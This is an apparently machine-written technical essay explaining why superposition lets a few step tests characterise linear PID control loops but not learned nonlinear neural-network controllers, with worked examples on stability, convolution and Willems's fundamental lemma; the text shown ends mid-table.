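# Why a few step tests suffice for linear controllers but not for learned nonlinear policies

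## Feedback loops, step tests and learned policies

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps refineries, chemical works, food factories and similar plants at the temperatures, pressures, levels and flows their operators want. Its basic unit is the feedback loop, in which a controller compares a measurement with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference. Before engineers rely on a new loop, they usually run a few step tests, in which they suddenly change one input, hold it at the new value and record the response. This practice comes from work with linear controllers, whose correction doubles when the error doubles. Researchers now also train neural networks as controllers, and their response need not be proportional to the error.

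### The parts of a loop

Kravaris and Kookos, in *Understanding Process Dynamics and Control*, describe a heat exchanger that uses sea water to cool a liquid stream from 100 °C to 50 °C. The designer has to assume a sea water temperature, say 20 °C, but the actual temperature is seldom exactly that. When the water is at 10 °C, the same flow cools the stream below 50 °C. So the exchanger needs a valve on the cooling water, a thermometer on the outgoing stream, and a controller that adjusts the valve according to the thermometer reading.

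The exchanger is the *plant*, the physical process under control (chemical engineers often just write "process"). The thermometer is the *sensor* and the valve is the *actuator*. The *controller*, now almost always a computer, turns the reading into a valve position. The temperature it has to hold, 50 °C, is the *setpoint*, and the difference between the setpoint and the measurement is the *error*. A *load disturbance* is any outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, such as a change in the sea-water temperature, a hotter or faster incoming stream, or the slow build-up of dirt on the exchanger's surfaces. Jechura (2017), in *Introduction to Feedback Control Systems*, calls it the load.

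The arrangement is a loop because the valve changes the temperature, the temperature changes the reading, and the reading changes the valve. Once such a loop has settled, an outside change can reach it through either the setpoint or the load, and engineers test both.

### What a PID controller computes

Most industrial controllers use one formula. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers were of the PID type, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Write $e$ for the error, $E$ for its integral since the controller was switched on, $\dot e$ for its rate of change and $u$ for the controller's output. The formula is then

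$$u = k_p\, e + k_i\, E + k_d\, \dot e.$$

The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the running total of past error, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing. The gains $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$ are constants that an engineer chooses when tuning the loop.

Suppose the exchanger's outlet is 2 °C too warm, the running total of the error is 6 degree-minutes, and the error is growing by 0.5 °C a minute. The error here is measurement minus setpoint, because a cooling valve has to open when the temperature is too high. Morgan and McMillan (2023) call a controller with this sign direct acting. With gains of 5, 1 and 4 and the output in percent of valve travel, the three terms are 10, 6 and 2 percent, so the controller opens the valve 18 percent beyond its resting position.

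If the whole history of the error doubles, every term doubles, and the valve opens by 36 percent. If two error histories are added, their outputs add as well. Engineers call this property *superposition*, and a controller that has it is linear. PID has it because multiplying by a constant, integrating and differentiating all preserve sums and multiples.

This holds only until the valve reaches a limit. If the valve rests at 50 percent open, tripling the error raises the controller's output to 104 percent, but the valve stops at 100. Engineers call this *saturation*. Åström and Murray point out that when a controller has a high proportional gain, the linear range may cover only a tenth of the span of the measured signal. A PID controller is therefore linear only while its output stays within the limits.

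In their simulated example, the proportional term alone left a permanent error after a step in the setpoint. The error was 50 percent of the step at a gain of 1, 33 percent at a gain of 2 and 17 percent at a gain of 5. Raising the gain also made the loop oscillate more, and at a gain of 8 it became unstable. The integral term adds up the error over time, so any remaining error would keep changing the output. A loop that settles must therefore settle with no error, even if the plant is nonlinear. The derivative term damps the oscillations but amplifies measurement noise, and many controllers leave it out.

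### The step test

To run a step test, an engineer lets the loop settle, abruptly changes the setpoint or the load, holds the change and records the measured variable until it settles again. The record shows the loop moving from one equilibrium to another, as Parisini (2021) describes it.

The Electric Power Research Institute's *Control System Tuning Assessment Guidelines* (2002), a manual for power stations, recommends setpoint steps of about 5 percent with the controller running. This size is a compromise, which UCSB's course slides *PID Controller Design, Tuning, and Troubleshooting* explain for a related test, where the engineer switches the controller to manual and steps its output to record the response of the plant alone. The step must be small enough to keep the plant's nonlinear behaviour out of the record, but large enough to stand out from noise and ordinary disturbances.

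In one of EPRI's examples, an operator lowers the setpoint for superheated steam from 1000 °F to 985 °F. The temperature falls to 980 °F, then settles at 985 °F. It went 5 degrees too far on a change of 15, so the *overshoot* is 33 percent, well above the usual aim of 5 to 20 percent that EPRI gives. The lecture notes *Design Criteria* define *rise time*, a measure of speed, as the time the response takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final value, which here means from 998.5 °F down to 986.5 °F. *Settling time* runs from the step until the response enters a narrow band around its final value and stays there. With the common choice of 2 percent, the band here is 0.3 degrees either side. *Steady error* is any remaining gap between the final value and the setpoint, which here is zero.

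The criteria for passing a step test depend on the loop. *MIL-HDBK-1003/3*, a United States military handbook, calls for a slight overshoot with shrinking peaks while the engineer tunes the proportional term of a building's temperature loop. After the engineer adds the integral term, the temperature should consistently return to the setpoint within about 5 to 10 minutes. Many process loops rise slowly to the new value without overshooting.

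Load disturbances, such as a drop in sea temperature, are harder to produce on demand. To imitate one, EPRI has the engineer put the controller in manual, move the actuator by about 5 percent, wait 10 to 30 seconds and switch the controller back on. The setpoint has not changed, so the measured variable should return to where it began, and the engineer checks how quickly and smoothly it does. In most loops this response differs from the response to a setpoint step, so EPRI recommends both tests.

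It also calls for the setpoint test at minimum, middle and maximum load, and the disturbance test in both directions at varying loads. If each disturbance direction were also tested at three loads, there would be nine records per loop. Ramp tests of the whole generating unit follow, so power engineers do not rely on step tests alone. Still, nine short records are very few compared with what will happen to the loop in twenty years of service.

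Engineers stop there partly to save labour. According to the UCSB slides, one person typically looks after 300 to 1000 loops, and long experiments on a slow process can reduce production or spoil the product. The other reason is theoretical. Zywno's *Introduction to Control Systems* points out that a loop may have to follow infinitely many different inputs and nobody can test them all, so engineers test with a few standard ones. The step is the usual choice for judging the transient because its sudden jump is so hard to follow. Zywno argues that if the responses to the standard inputs are adequate, the response to any combination of them will be adequate too. This argument assumes that the loop is linear and time-invariant (LTI), meaning that it obeys superposition and responds in the same way whenever the input arrives.

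### State, stability and the region of attraction

A trace shows one measured variable, but a loop's behavior usually depends on more than one. The *state* is the full set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the loop will do next. For a single tank, the state is the level, and for two connected tanks it is both levels. If the controller has an integral term, the state also includes that term's running total, so two moments with the same temperature on the display can be different states, and the loop can behave differently after each.

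An *operating point* is a condition of plant and controller that the loop will stay in if nothing disturbs it. The textbook chapter *Stability* gives the example of a car on cruise control at 50 miles an hour. In the sense that matters to a plant operator, an operating point is *stable* if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. Mathematicians call this asymptotic stability and use "stable" alone for the weaker property that the loop stays nearby but may not return.

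The word "small" matters. Caltech's *Dynamic Behavior*, a companion page to Åström and Murray's textbook, keeps a separate term, global behaviour, for what a nonlinear system does far from its equilibrium points. The *region of attraction* of an operating point is the set of all starting states from which the loop returns to it. A one-line example has such a region with a sharp edge. Let $x$ be the distance from the operating point, and let it change at the rate

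$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + x^3.$$

Near zero, the cubic term is negligible and $x$ decays. It still decays to zero from 0.9, though slowly at first, but from 1.1 the cubic term dominates and $x$ grows without limit. The operating point at zero is stable, and its region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1.

### How training produces a policy

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule that turns measurements into actions. A PID formula would qualify, but a learned policy is usually a neural network, which computes layers of weighted sums and passes each sum through a nonlinear function. The network has thousands of weights or more, while PID has three gains. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than an engineer choosing them one by one.

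The most common training procedure in the control literature is reinforcement learning. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020) describe the general scheme in *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers*. At each moment the policy receives a state (in this literature, often just a vector of measurements), outputs an action and receives a reward, a number that scores how desirable the result was. Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the expected total reward.

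*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simple version for a system with four state variables. Each trial starts from a random state with every variable within 0.08 of zero. At each step, the program samples an action from the network's probability distribution, clips it to between −10 and 10, and advances the simulation. Each step earns one point while two of the variables, a position and an angle, stay within 0.2 of zero. After each trial, the program adjusts the network's weights to make the actions of high-scoring trials more likely. The final policy is trained only on the states these trials pass through.

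One reason to run such a procedure on a simulator is that it may need tens of thousands of trials, and another is safety. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out putting half-trained controllers on a working chemical plant because of safety and cost. It also argues that simulators seldom capture how a real chemical process behaves, so it prefers to train on historical plant data, which is called offline reinforcement learning. According to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the weakness of this approach is that the policy may later run into situations that the data hardly cover.

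A more modest way to use an existing controller is imitation, which trains the network to reproduce the controller's actions. In *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026), the network first imitates an established controller offline, with no contact with the plant. A weighted mix of the network's and the controller's actions then runs the process while reinforcement learning refines the network. In the early runs, most of the action comes from the established controller.

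However the weights are obtained, training usually stops before the policy is deployed. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) describes one such case at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. The team trained nonlinear policies on a linear simulation fitted to measurements of the instrument, and varied the simulation during training to make the policies more robust. They then removed the randomness by keeping only the mean action, tested the result on selected disturbances and off-nominal plant parameters, and installed it in place of the existing controller with no further training or adaptation. The deployed policy was a fixed function, time-invariant like a PID controller with fixed gains, but nonlinear. Since the simulated plant was linear, all the nonlinearity in the simulated loop came from the policy.

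Training can also produce a linear controller. Lawrence and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to pick the three gains of a PID controller, so the result was an ordinary linear controller. Training can also continue while the controller is in use. In *Reinforcement learning enabled turnkey soliton generation in a 4H-SiC microresonator* (2026), the controller of an optical chip starts with all its trainable weights at zero and updates them on the device while it runs. A step test of such a controller may no longer describe its behavior a week later. The simpler and more common case is a network whose weights are frozen after training.

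Suppose the exchanger's owner replaces the PID controller with a frozen neural network. An engineer moves the setpoint from 50 °C to 52 °C, once with each controller. The two traces are identical, with the same rise time, the same small overshoot and no steady-state error, so both controllers pass the test. The following month the sea is 8 degrees warmer, the incoming stream flows a third faster, and someone raises the setpoint to 60 °C. What can the engineer infer from the test about how each controller will behave in these untested conditions?

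## How superposition makes a few step responses describe a linear loop

If the exchanger is linear, as the PID controller is, the whole loop is LTI. (Real exchangers are only approximately linear, since valves saturate and have curved flow characteristics.) The engineer can then use two short tests, one of the setpoint and one of the load, to calculate the response to any other setpoint change and to any other load that enters at the same place, whatever the size of the change or the starting state.

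### Scaling, adding and delaying

An LTI loop has three properties when it starts at rest and every signal is measured as a deviation from the operating point. For example, 52 °C counts as 2 if the operating point is 50 °C.

*Homogeneity* means that multiplying the input by a number multiplies the output by the same number. If a setpoint step of 2 degrees overshoots by 0.4 degrees, a step of 6 degrees overshoots by 1.2 degrees. *Additivity* means that the output for two combined inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. If the setpoint and the load change at the same time, the response is therefore the sum of the responses to each change alone. Together, these two properties make up superposition. The textbook chapter *Process Models* states that if $u_1$ gives $y_1$ and $u_2$ gives $y_2$, then $au_1 + bu_2$ gives $ay_1 + by_2$. The third property, time invariance, means that a delayed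 input gives the same output with the same delay.

*Input/output system responses (I)* (Zheng, 2024) proves superposition in a few lines. In an LTI system, the rate of change of each state variable is a weighted sum of the state variables and the inputs, with constant weights. If we multiply one solution by $a$ and another by $b$ and add them, their rates of change add in the same proportions, so the sum also solves the equations, for the inputs combined in those proportions. A linear plant and a PID controller both have equations of this form, and connecting them in a loop gives another set of the same form.

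Homogeneity also lets engineers quote overshoot as a percentage. If the power station's steam-temperature loop is linear, the 33 percent overshoot measured for a 15-degree change also applies to a 30-degree change.

### Building any input out of steps

Let $h(t)$ be the recorded response to a setpoint step of size 1 at time zero. An engineer who tested with a step of 2 divides the trace by 2 to get $h(t)$.

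Now take any other setpoint signal $r(t)$ that starts from zero, however irregular, and approximate it with a staircase. At time $t_1$ the staircase rises by $\Delta r_1$, at $t_2$ by $\Delta r_2$, and so on, with negative values where it goes down. Each stair is a step that starts late and has its own height. By time invariance, a unit step at $t_k$ produces the response $h(t - t_k)$. By homogeneity, a step of height $\Delta r_k$ produces $\Delta r_k\, h(t-t_k)$. By additivity, the whole staircase produces the sum:

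$$y(t) \approx \sum_{t_k \le t} \Delta r_k\, h(t - t_k).$$

Everything on the right is known before anyone applies the new input. As the stairs get narrower, the staircase approaches the true signal and the sum becomes an integral,

$$y(t) = \int_0^t \dot r(\tau)\, h(t-\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $\dot r$ is the rate at which the setpoint changes.

Textbooks usually write this with the *impulse response* instead, the response to a very short pulse of area 1. A pulse of width $\varepsilon$ and height $1/\varepsilon$ is an upward step followed by an equal downward step $\varepsilon$ later, so its response is $[h(t) - h(t-\varepsilon)]/\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this becomes the slope of the step response, $g(t) = dh/dt$. If the output does not jump at the instant of the step, integration by parts turns the formula above into

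$$y(t) = \int_0^t g(t-\tau)\, r(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

This operation is *convolution*. The output at any moment is a weighted sum of all past inputs, and $g$ gives each input's weight according to how long ago it arrived. Slides from the University of Illinois derive the same formula by cutting the input into narrow pulses, again using only superposition and time invariance.

Rose-Hulman's *Impulse Response, Step Response, and Convolution* notes that engineers record step responses because an impulse is hard to apply to a plant, and that the impulse response can be derived from the step response. Some industrial controllers use the recorded response directly. In model predictive control, a computer repeatedly plans a sequence of future valve moves. Its model of the plant can be a list of output values at successive samples after a unit step, as O'Reilly's *Discrete Step and Impulse Response Models*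 explains.

### Predictions from one trace

Consider a tank whose level, in centimetres, rises each minute by an amount equal to the controller's output. The controller is proportional with a gain of 0.5, and the error is setpoint minus measurement, because the inlet valve has to open when the level is too low. The level $y$ then follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = 0.5\,(r - y), \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2\frac{dy}{dt} + y = r.$$

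Control engineers abbreviate such equations by writing $s$ for "rate of change of", which turns the second form into $(2s+1)\,y = r$. The ratio of output to input, $1/(2s+1)$, is the *transfer function* of the loop. In this notation $1/s$ stands for integration, and the transfer function of two blocks in series is the product of their separate transfer functions.

A setpoint step of 1 cm gives the trace

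$$h(t) = 1 - e^{-t/2}.$$

The level has covered 63 percent of the distance after 2 minutes, 86 percent after 4 and 98 percent after 8. Suppose the engineer records this curve and runs no further tests.

A 3 cm step gives $3(1 - e^{-t/2})$, which is 1.9 cm after 2 minutes. If an operator raises the setpoint by 1 cm and puts it back 2 minutes later, the response is $h(t) - h(t-2)$, so at 4 minutes the level is still 0.23 cm too high.

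Now let the setpoint rise steadily by 1 cm a minute. A staircase with 1 cm stairs at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 minutes predicts a level of 2.29 cm at 4 minutes. Stairs half as high and twice as frequent predict 2.275. The exact answer comes from integrating the step response, a rule that Parisini gives for ramps in general:

$$y(t) = \int_0^t \left(1 - e^{-\tau/2}\right) d\tau = t - 2 + 2e^{-t/2}.$$

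At 4 minutes this is 2.271. Once the last term has decayed, the level stays 2 cm behind the setpoint for as long as the ramp continues. The step test ended with no steady error, but this lag can still be read from its trace, because the 2 is the area between the step response and its final value.

The exchanger's PID loop works the same way. Raising the setpoint from 50 °C to 60 °C is five times the tested change of 2 °C, so the engineer multiplies the recorded response by five. The warmer sea is a load, and the setpoint test did not record the loop's response to a load. The faster incoming stream is a harder case because it also changes how quickly the exchanger responds, so the loop is no longer the one the engineer tested.

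### Why the starting state does not affect stability

So far the loop has started at rest. If the tank starts with the level at $y(0)$, the solution gains one term:

$$y(t) = y(0)\,e^{-t/2} + \int_0^t g(t-\tau)\, r(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

The first part depends only on the starting state and the second only on the input. Starting the level 5 cm too high adds $5e^{-t/2}$ to the response, whatever the setpoint, and starting it 10 cm too high adds twice as much.

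*Process Models* gives the general version for more state variables, in which the first part is a sum of terms $C_k e^{\alpha_k t}$. The exponents $\alpha_k$, called the *poles* of the system, are the values of $s$ at which the denominator of the transfer function is zero. (When two poles coincide, $C_k$ becomes a polynomial in $t$, but the conclusions below still hold.) The plant and the controller's gains determine the exponents, and the starting state determines only the coefficients $C_k$. If every exponent has a negative real part, every term decays, whatever its coefficient. If one exponent has a positive real part, its term grows from almost any starting state, however small.

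A stable linear loop therefore has no boundary beyond which the state fails to return, unlike the earlier example, $dx/dt = -x + x^3$. Without the cubic term, the state in that example returns to zero from 1.1 and from 1,000. The region of attraction of a stable linear loop is the whole state space, so an engineer who has established stability for small deviations doesn't need to test large ones separately.

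The size of the input does not matter either. Convolution limits the output to at most the largest input times the total area under $|g|$. For the tank this area is 1, so a setpoint that stays within 10 cm of the operating point cannot move the level more than 10 cm from it. Dennis Bernstein's *From the Editor* (IEEE Control Systems Magazine, 2009) lists both facts among the properties that linear systems have and nonlinear ones can lack: local stability is global, and a stable system turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs.

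### A perfect setpoint response from an unstable loop

All this requires that the engineer has established stability, and a setpoint trace alone does not do so. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, and Johansson, in *The closed-loop system*, warn students with the same example. The plant is $1/(s-1)$. Written out, with a load $d$ that enters together with the controller's output $u$, this is

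$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y + u + d,$$

so any deviation grows as $e^t$ unless the controller stops it. The controller is $(s-1)/s$, which equals $1 - 1/s$. In PID terms it has a proportional gain of 1, an integral gain of −1 and no derivative term.

Multiplying the two blocks gives

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\cdot\frac{s-1}{s} = \frac{1}{s},$$

because the factor $s-1$ cancels. From setpoint to output, the closed loop is then $1/(s+1)$. A unit setpoint step gives $1 - e^{-t}$, a smooth rise with no overshoot and no steady error. It would pass any criterion for a step test.

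A unit load step gives

$$y(t) = \frac{e^{t} - e^{-t}}{2},$$

which soon grows as $e^t/2$. After 5 minutes the output is 74 times the size of the load. The controller's output, meanwhile, settles smoothly at −1, so a trace of the valve signal would also look healthy. Inside the controller, the proportional and integral terms are both growing without limit, and they cancel each other almost perfectly.

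The mechanism is easier to follow in the state variables. The loop has two, the output $y$ and the integral of the error, $I$. Substituting the controller's formula into the plant's equation and subtracting the equation for $I$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(y - I) = (y - I) + d.$$

The difference $y - I$ grows by itself, and the load also drives it, but the setpoint $r$ does not appear in the equation. If the loop starts exactly at rest, $y - I$ stays zero through every setpoint change, so running more setpoint tests would not reveal the growth.

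On real equipment, the instability would soon show in the trace, because measurement noise or a slightly wrong gain would make $y - I$ nonzero, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 7 minutes. The unstable case therefore mainly misleads people who rely on simulations. A milder version does occur in real plants. For example, the PI controller $(50s+1)/s$ cancels the slow factor of the stable plant $1/(50s+1)$. The setpoint response is again $1/(s+1)$ and settles to within 2 percent in 4 minutes. After a unit load step, however, the output peaks at about 0.018 and then takes another 36 minutes to fall by half. Noise will not reveal this in a setpoint test, because the hidden part of the state decays instead of growing.

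### The gang of four

A basic loop consists of a plant with transfer function $P$ and a controller with transfer function $C$. Three signals enter the loop from outside: the setpoint, the load and the measurement noise. An engineer cares about how each of them affects at least three others: the true value of the controlled variable, the measured value and the controller's output. This gives nine relations. The textbook chapter *Controller Design* derives them all and finds that, apart from signs, they involve only four different transfer functions when the controller acts on the error alone. Control engineers call them the *gang of four*.

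| Transfer function | Where it appears | In the unstable example |
|---|---|---|
| $PC/(1+PC)$ | setpoint to measured output; load to controller output, with the sign reversed | $1/(s+1)$, stable |
| $P/(1+PC)$ | load to measured output | $s/[(s+1)(s-1)]$, unstable |
| $C/(1+PC)$ | setpoint to controller output; noise to controller output, with the sign reversed | $(s-1)/(s+1)$, stable |
| $1/(1+PC)$ | setpoint to error; noise to measured output | $s/(s+1)$, stable |

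A loop is *internally stable* if all four transfer functions are stable. Johansson states this as a theorem for loops with one measurement and one actuator, and adds the condition that any separate block handling the setpoint must also be stable. With such a block, *Controller Design* counts six transfer functions, and Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Requirements*, count seven because they include the error signal. *Controller Design* criticizes most control papers for plotting only the measured output after a setpoint change, which is one of the six.

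Two step tests, with two signals recorded in each, are enough to find the loop's four transfer functions. A setpoint step gives $PC/(1+PC)$ from the measured output and $C/(1+PC)$ from the controller's output. A load step gives $P/(1+PC)$. The fourth, $1/(1+PC)$, is 1 minus the first, so it needs no separate test. Bernhardsson and Åström advise designers to build in access points where an engineer can add a test signal and read the result.

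This is why the power-station manual pairs a setpoint test with a disturbance test. If a loop were exactly linear, two of its nine records would be enough, and the other seven would repeat them at other loads or in the opposite direction. Apart from averaging out noise, those seven are useful only because the plant may not be linear.

The number of step tests grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose a distillation column has two temperature setpoints and three load disturbances that enter at different places. These five inputs require five step tests, each recording two temperatures and two controller outputs, for twenty traces in all. A sixth input would add one test and four traces. Combinations of inputs require no extra tests, since the engineer can calculate the response to a simultaneous change in all five by adding traces.

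### What a real step record misses

The calculations so far assume that $h(t)$ is known exactly. A measured step response is noisy, ends at some point and contains little information about fast behaviour.

*Process Models* suggests recording the measurement while nothing is changing, which shows how big the noise is. Noise causes the most trouble when someone differentiates the trace to get $g$. If the readings are off by up to 0.01 and come every 0.1 minutes, the calculated slope can be off by 0.2, while the tank's true slope is 0.5 at its steepest.

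A record can also end too early. If an engineer stops recording the tank after 4 minutes, the trace is still 14 percent short of its final value and the engineer has to guess the rest. A slow tail, such as the load response of the plant with the 50-minute lag, can look like a steady offset in a short record.

Fast behaviour is hard to measure from a step response because a step consists mostly of low frequencies. The amplitude of its components is inversely proportional to their frequency, so a component at a hundred times the frequency has a hundredth of the amplitude and is easily lost in the noise. According to *Process Models*, engineers can rarely determine more than three parameters from a step response. As an illustration, it plots the responses of plants with two lags in series whose total is fixed. The curves nearly coincide whether the lags are equal or one is a tenth of the other.

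Differences this small can determine whether a loop is stable. Åström uses pairs of plants to show that comparing step responses without feedback can mislead. For example, the step responses of $100/(s+1)$ and the same plant with two additional lags of 0.025 minutes each never differ by more than 5 percent of the final value. With a proportional controller with a gain of 1 around each plant, the first loop is stable and very fast, but the second is unstable because the two small lags delay the feedback too much for such a fast loop. Åström advises comparing the closed-loop responses instead, where the difference is obvious. Testing with the controller running, as the power-station manual recommends for setpoint steps, measures the closed-loop response with the controller that will stay in service.

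### When one experiment is rich enough

The argument doesn't require the input to be a step. In 2005 Willems, Rapisarda, Markovsky and De Moor published a theorem, now known as Willems's fundamental lemma, that gives an exact condition under which one record of a linear system fully describes it.

A sampled input signal is *persistently exciting of order k* if every sequence of $k$ values is a weighted sum of the signal's overlapping windows of $k$ consecutive samples. The usual definition makes these windows the columns of a Hankel matrix and requires its rows to be linearly independent. A nonzero constant input has order 1, since all its windows are identical. A step can have any order $k$ if the record includes at least $k-1$ samples at rest before the step and $k$ samples from the step onwards.

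Suppose a system has $n$ state variables and is *controllable*, meaning that its inputs can steer the state anywhere. If the recorded input was persistently exciting of order $n + L$, then the input-output sequences of length $L$ that the system can produce are exactly the weighted sums of the length-$L$ windows in the record. *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025) notes that the record needs at least $(n+L)(m+1) - 1$ samples, where $m$ is the number of inputs.

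The tank is small enough to check by hand. Sample it every 1.39 minutes, the time in which the level covers half the remaining distance to the setpoint. There is one state variable and one input, so for stretches of two samples the minimum is five samples. Let the setpoint be 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Starting from rest, the level is 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.75. Apart from a first window of zeros, the record contains three windows:

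| Window | Setpoint, first sample | Setpoint, second sample | Level, first sample | Level, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Now suppose the level starts at 2 and the setpoint is 6, then 0, which is unlike any case tested so far. The only combination of windows that matches these three numbers is −6 times A, plus 2 times B, plus 4 times C, and its last entry is 4. The tank's equation gives the same value, because the level goes halfway from 2 to 6. The prediction required neither the equation nor a separate measurement of the effect of the starting state.

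*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* includes a larger example, a simulated car driving to a target position. On flat ground the car is LTI, and the formula gives a minimum of 51 samples for the prediction length used. With far fewer samples, a controller that planned directly from recorded data failed because its planning problem had no solution. With 51, it behaved the same as a controller with the exact model, and more data did not improve it further.

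How much excitation is necessary depends on how much the engineer knows in advance. Shakouri and colleagues proved that only persistently exciting inputs give a complete record for every controllable system of a given size and every starting state. But an engineer has one particular plant, and *A note on input signal generators* (Yang and Lee, 2026) shows that an input with about half the usual richness suffices for almost all systems with one input and one output, and almost all starting states. With ten state variables, a sum of five sine waves and a constant is enough, whereas the original condition requires ten sine waves and a constant.

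The cancellation example fails the lemma's controllability condition when the setpoint is the input, because the setpoint cannot influence $y - I$. According to *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021), sufficiently rich data from an uncontrollable system still cover all behaviour that begins in the part of the state space that the input can reach. Behaviour that begins outside that part can be missing from the data. This loop's instability lies outside it, so a richer setpoint signal would not help. The load does reach both state variables, so a rich enough load signal would satisfy the lemma's conditions.

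Exciting an unstable loop for long is unwise. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) shows that several short records can replace a long one if together they are rich enough. In its example, five short runs need at least 30 samples in total, while a single run needs at least 14, but each short run can end before the system's state grows too large.

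All of these results hold exactly only for noise-free data, as *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) points out. With noise, it also matters how strongly the input excites each pattern. In *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications*, Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues (2022) therefore replace the yes-or-no test with one that uses singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern in the data. By this measure, a step is a poor input. For windows of three samples, the smallest singular value of a unit step stays below 0.58 however long the engineer holds the step, because each extra sample only adds another window of ones. For an input that switches randomly between +1 and −1, the smallest singular value grows roughly as the square root of the record's length and reaches about 10 after a hundred samples.

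The lemma also assumes linearity. Its excitation condition concerns only the input, so an engineer can satisfy it on a nonlinear loop and still calculate wrong predictions. When *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* moved the simulated car to bumpy ground and added measurement noise, the data-driven controller needed more samples to stabilize the car, and some error remained. *Process Models* recommends checking linearity separately by repeating the step at other sizes and other operating conditions. If a step of 4 degrees does not give twice the trace of a step of 2, the engineer cannot use either trace to predict a step of 10.

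## Linear controllers on plants that are not linear

On a real plant, that check fails once the steps are large enough. Schoukens and Ljung (2019) write in *Nonlinear System Identification* that "the real world is nonlinear and time varying." This is the strongest objection to treating linear controllers and learned policies differently. If no plant is linear, then no real loop is LTI, and nine step records at a power station proved nothing about other conditions. A neural network would then only add one more nonlinearity to a loop that already had several.

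The objection is right about the theorem. But with a fixed linear controller, the engineer knows how the controller responds at every state, and only the plant's response can change. Often the engineer also knows roughly how it changes, because the change comes from a physical part such as a valve or a pipe.

### What breaks superposition in ordinary loops

Much of the nonlinearity comes from the control valve. The review *Control Valve Stiction Identification, Modelling, Quantification and Control* (2011) lists backlash, saturation, hysteresis, stiction and dead zones among valve defects.

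Saturation can limit the region of attraction around an operating point even if everything else is linear. The unstable plant in the cancellation example was $dy/dt = y + u$. With the proportional controller $u = -2y$ and no actuator limits, every deviation decays as $e^{-t}$. If the actuator is limited to ±1, a deviation of 1.1 grows, because the plant pushes it up at a rate of 1.1 and the controller can push back at a rate of only 1. The region of attraction shrinks from the whole line to the interval between −1 and 1. A step test of 0.1 does not reveal this, but the engineer can calculate the boundary from the actuator's limits.

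Most valves also have a curved characteristic. Lund University's *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Cont'd*, a set of lecture slides, shows three standard shapes: quick opening, linear and equal percentage. In an equal-percentage valve, equal steps of travel raise the flow by the same proportion, so the valve's gain, which is the slope of the curve, is proportional to the flow. The gain is four times as high at 80 percent of full flow as at 20 percent.

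*Stiction* is static friction that holds the valve still until the force is large enough to make it jump. It breaks superposition for small signals. If a valve moves only after the controller's output has changed by 1 percent, a 4 percent change moves it but a 0.4 percent change does not, so a smaller test step makes the problem worse. With integral action, the loop can then oscillate indefinitely, because the integral term builds up until the valve jumps too far, then builds up in the other direction. An older paper, *Control Loop Performance Assessment. 1. A Qualitative Approach for Stiction Diagnosis*, estimates that 20 to 30 percent of all control loops oscillate because of static friction or hysteresis. Other papers apply the same range only to loops that already oscillate, which would make the problem much rarer. The textbook chapter *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation* warns that practically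 all tuning devices react to such an oscillation by lowering the controller's gain, which only lengthens the oscillation's period.

The process behind the valve is rarely linear either, so its measured gain depends on the test signal. Schoukens and Ljung give an example in which the output is the arctangent of the input. They fitted a straight line to it using three test signals with the same peak value. A Gaussian random signal, which is mostly near zero, gave the steepest line, and a sine wave, which is mostly near its peaks, gave the flattest.

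Feedback hides some of a plant's nonlinearity. Stanford University's *Control Engineering* (2003) shows that a high controller gain makes the output follow the setpoint almost regardless of the plant's own gain. If the plant gain times the controller gain is 50 and there is no integral term, the output settles at 50/51 of the setpoint, or 98 percent. If the plant's gain then halves, the output settles at 25/26, or 96 percent. So the steady values of a closed loop can look much more linear than those of the plant inside it, though its transients show more of the plant's nonlinearity.

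### One controller at three operating points

In *Gain Scheduling*, Bernhardsson and Åström simulate a PI controller that drives a process through a nonlinear valve. They make small setpoint changes at outputs of 0.2, 1 and 5, and find that the loop is "either too slow or unstable".

The following numbers reproduce this behaviour. Let the flow through the valve be $v = u^4$, where $u$ is the controller's output. The process has three lags of one minute each, $1/(s+1)^3$, and the controller is $0.15\,(1 + 1/s)$. Near an operating point, a small change in $u$ changes the flow by $m$ times as much, where $m = 4u^3$ is the slope of the valve curve. Multiplying the blocks gives

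$$0.15\,\frac{s+1}{s}\cdot m\cdot\frac{1}{(s+1)^3} = \frac{k}{s(s+1)^2}, \qquad k = 0.15\,m.$$

One of the three lags cancels, which is harmless here because it is stable and short.

We can find the largest stable $k$ by following a sine wave with a period of 6.3 minutes once around the loop. The integrator ($1/s$) delays the wave by a quarter of a period and leaves its size unchanged. Each remaining lag delays it by an eighth of a period and shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. The wave therefore returns half a period late and $k/2$ times as large. Feedback subtracts the returning wave, but the half-period delay has already reversed its sign, so it adds to the original. The wave shrinks on each trip and the loop is stable if $k$ is below 2, but the wave grows if $k$ is above 2.

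In steady state the output equals the flow, so the valve slope at output $y$ is $4y^{3/4}$.

| Output | Valve slope | $k$ | Response to a small setpoint step |
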